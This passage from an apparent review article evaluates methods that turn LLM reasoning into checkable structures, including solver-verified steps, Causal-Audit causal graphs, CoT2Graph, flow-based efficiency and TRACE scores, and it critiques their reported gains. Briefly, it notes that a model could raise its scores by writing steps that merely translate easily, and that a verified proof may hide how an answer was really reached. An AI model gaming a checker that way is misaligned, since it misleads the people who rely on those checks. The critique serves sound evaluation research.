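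| GPT-4o-mini | 71% → 78% | 37% → 19% | 22% → 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 69% → 70% | 38% → 26% | 26% → 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% → 57% | 42% → 19% | 9% → 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% → 53% | 38% → 25% | 18% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 71% | 47% → 31% | 16% → 36% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74% → 75% | 42% → 27% | 24% → 41% |

The share of unverified steps fell for every model, but this partly reflects the retries. Suppose the translation fails at random for 40% of correct steps. With one retry, only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% would remain unverified, even if the reasoning hadn't improved. The same solver and translator also produce the final scores, so a model could score better by learning to write steps that translate easily. GPT-4o-mini, which also did the translating and judging, had the largest gain in correct answers.

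The gains in accuracy are better evidence that the checks improve reasoning, but they are small for most of the models, and there were exceptions on individual benchmarks. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that were unverified fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%.

Hu and colleagues also used the rejected steps and their corrections to train three models to backtrack without a solver. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy rose to 68%, compared with 57% when it used the solver. They report that the quality of its steps improved too, but their measure multiplies the share of verified steps by whether the answer was correct, so higher accuracy alone raises it. Averaging their separate figures for unverified steps gives 42% before training and 43% after, so the steps were no easier to verify.

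A verified chain doesn't show how the model reached its answer either, because the model could produce the answer first and then write a valid proof of it. This is fine for many purposes, since a reader who can check a proof doesn't need to know how its author found it. It becomes a problem when the premises are incomplete or the question calls for judgement, because a model can then often find valid-looking support for either side.

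### Building a causal graph that can be audited

Everyday causal questions rarely have proofs. *Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build and check causal chains for such questions, including some from WIQA, the dataset behind the influence graphs in CURIOUS. The model is given only the question, without the paragraph that accompanies it in WIQA. Unlike CURIOUS, *Causal-Audit* calculates an answer from the sign on each edge.

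Starting from a change such as a storm, the model proposes effects, keeps the ones that seem most likely to lead to the outcome in question, and repeats this for up to four rounds. Software then lists the paths that connect the change to the outcome. The model checks whether any event on a path contradicts the original change and estimates its confidence in each link. Software multiplies these confidences and drops any path below 0.6. In this example, the numbers are invented:

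```
storm --(+)--> wind --(+)--> waves --(+)--> erosion
   confidence: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.73      effect: more erosion

storm --(-)--> visitors --(+)--> trampling --(+)--> erosion
   confidence: 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.65      effect: less erosion
```

Both paths survive, but they disagree. The system measures how clear the combined evidence is by dividing the difference between the two sides by their total, then multiplying by log(1 + number of paths):

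```
(0.73 - 0.65) / (0.73 + 0.65) × log(3) = 0.06
```

If both paths had led to more erosion, the result would have been 1.10. The calculation gives the answer when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is weak, the model reads the surviving paths and gives its own answer, which is used if the two differ. So the graph determines the answer only some of the time, and the model can bypass it on the questions where the graph is least clear.

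The same kind of model that proposed a link also judges it. If it has wrongly learned that storms make waves smaller, it will probably approve that link too. The threshold also makes long chains harder to keep, since the confidences of five links at 90% each multiply to 0.59, just below the cutoff.

On 212 WIQA questions with the answer "more" or "less", Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.1% when answering directly and 67.9% with the graph method. Mistral 7B rose from 31.1% to 65.1%, and Ministral 3 8B from 44.3% to 60.4%. Always answering "less" would have scored 53.3%, which makes the lower direct scores of the two Mistral models suspicious. They may reflect unreadable answers or a tendency to reverse the direction of the effect, and fixing either problem could produce much of the gain without better causal reasoning.

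The reported accuracies are also the best of multiple attempts. Llama's 67.9% matches the highest accuracy among the twelve settings the researchers tried on WIQA. The lowest was 62.3%, which is still higher than Llama's accuracy when answering directly, so the method probably helped, but the gain was smaller than the one reported.

### Drawing a graph of finished reasoning

Researchers can also let a model reason in ordinary prose and turn the text into a graph afterwards, which doesn't restrict the model or affect its accuracy. But the graph then describes the text, not the computation that produced the answer. For example, a graph of the invalid search records in the maze experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues could describe the text accurately without showing how the model found the right path.

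Such graphs can still help predict whether an answer is right. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, built a tool called CoT2Graph and used it on three reasoning models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Software divides a chain into steps, and a language model labels how each pair of steps is related, for example as an inference or a repetition. A separate neural network, which is given the graph but not the text, then predicts whether the final answer is correct.

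| Reasoning model | Prediction from length alone | Prediction from a tree | Prediction from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The shape of the reasoning therefore contains some information about correctness, but length alone provides much of it. The predictions were still useful for choosing among several answers. When the smallest DeepSeek model answered each of 600 questions five times, its average accuracy was 43.2%. Picking the answer predicted from its graph to be most likely correct raised this to 54.5%. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 68.3%.

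For correct answers, the predictor relied most on the first 20% to 25% of the steps, which mostly set up the problem and planned the solution. For incorrect answers, it relied more on steps in the middle that combined many earlier lines of reasoning. Banfi and colleagues note that these findings explain their predictor, not the language model. A step that combines too much could cause an error, or a model that is already failing to solve the problem could write more of these steps.

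The graphs were almost useless for finding false statements. A version of the network that classified individual steps found about two thirds of the redundant steps, but only 8% of the steps with a hallucination, meaning an error within the step such as a wrong calculation. A false step can occupy the same place in an argument as a true one, so a person looking only at the graph would probably miss it too.

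Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by using logic puzzles, where software can check each claim against the rules and the solution. Their graphs show which claims a model inferred from which others. They also define a measure of how focused the reasoning is. Equal amounts of "flow" start at the claims that rest on no earlier ones, and each claim passes its flow on in equal parts to the claims that follow from it. Then:

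```
efficiency = (log N - H) / (log N - log S)
```

N is the number of claims in the graph, S is the smallest number needed to state the solution, and H is the entropy of the flow, which is higher when the flow is more spread out. Suppose a graph has 100 claims and the solution needs 10. Efficiency is 0 if the flow is spread evenly over all 100 claims, about 0.5 if it is spread evenly over 32, and 1 if it is spread evenly over 10.

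Efficiency had almost no correlation with the length of the text. Longer chains mostly contained more checking relative to the reasoning that supported the solution. On a puzzle called Tents, failed attempts were less than half as efficient as successful ones, had larger graphs and made their first mistake earlier. But the number of claims was a better indicator of errors than efficiency. Its correlation with the share of true claims was −0.67, compared with 0.37 for efficiency. The researchers attribute the stronger correlation to difficulty, since harder puzzles lead to both larger graphs and more mistakes.

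The connections are also less reliable than the claims, because a language model has to infer them from the text. The researchers checked 200 of these inferences by hand, counting an inference as wrong if even one premise was missing, and found that 75.5% were completely correct.

Difficulty may also explain much of the correlation between argument structure and accuracy in *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026). The paper labels each sentence by its role in an argument, such as claim, evidence or rebuttal, and scores how well the roles fit together. Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, the score's correlation with accuracy was 0.74. But on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had nearly identical scores (0.582 and 0.581) and very different accuracies (32% and 92%), so a reader could not use the score to tell which of the two to trust.

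### Do people catch more errors?

A structure that software can check may still not help a person check it. Lan and colleagues call their graphs auditable and illustrate this with a medical example in which the graph method gave the right answer and a chain of thought gave the wrong one. The example shows what a reader could inspect, but not whether readers would find the mistake when the graph is wrong. The 2021 study of influence graphs can't settle this either, because it had no new group of judges who worked without graphs.

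Measuring only how often people judge answers correctly can be misleading. Suppose reviewers see 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a structure | 10 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 74% |
| With a structure | 5 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 81% |

The reviewers make better judgements overall with the structure, but catch only half as many errors, because they are more willing to accept answers and most answers are right. A useful study would therefore report how many wrong answers people catch, how many right ones they reject, and how confident they feel. It would also need wrong answers with convincing structures, like the program that prints 48, because obvious mistakes would make any format look easy to check.

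Reviewers may also disagree about what a piece of reasoning is doing. When three senior researchers labelled 400 sentences for Kim and Yang, their agreement was 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Fixed fields could reduce this kind of disagreement by labelling which sentence is the premise, but they don't help the reader decide whether the premise is true.
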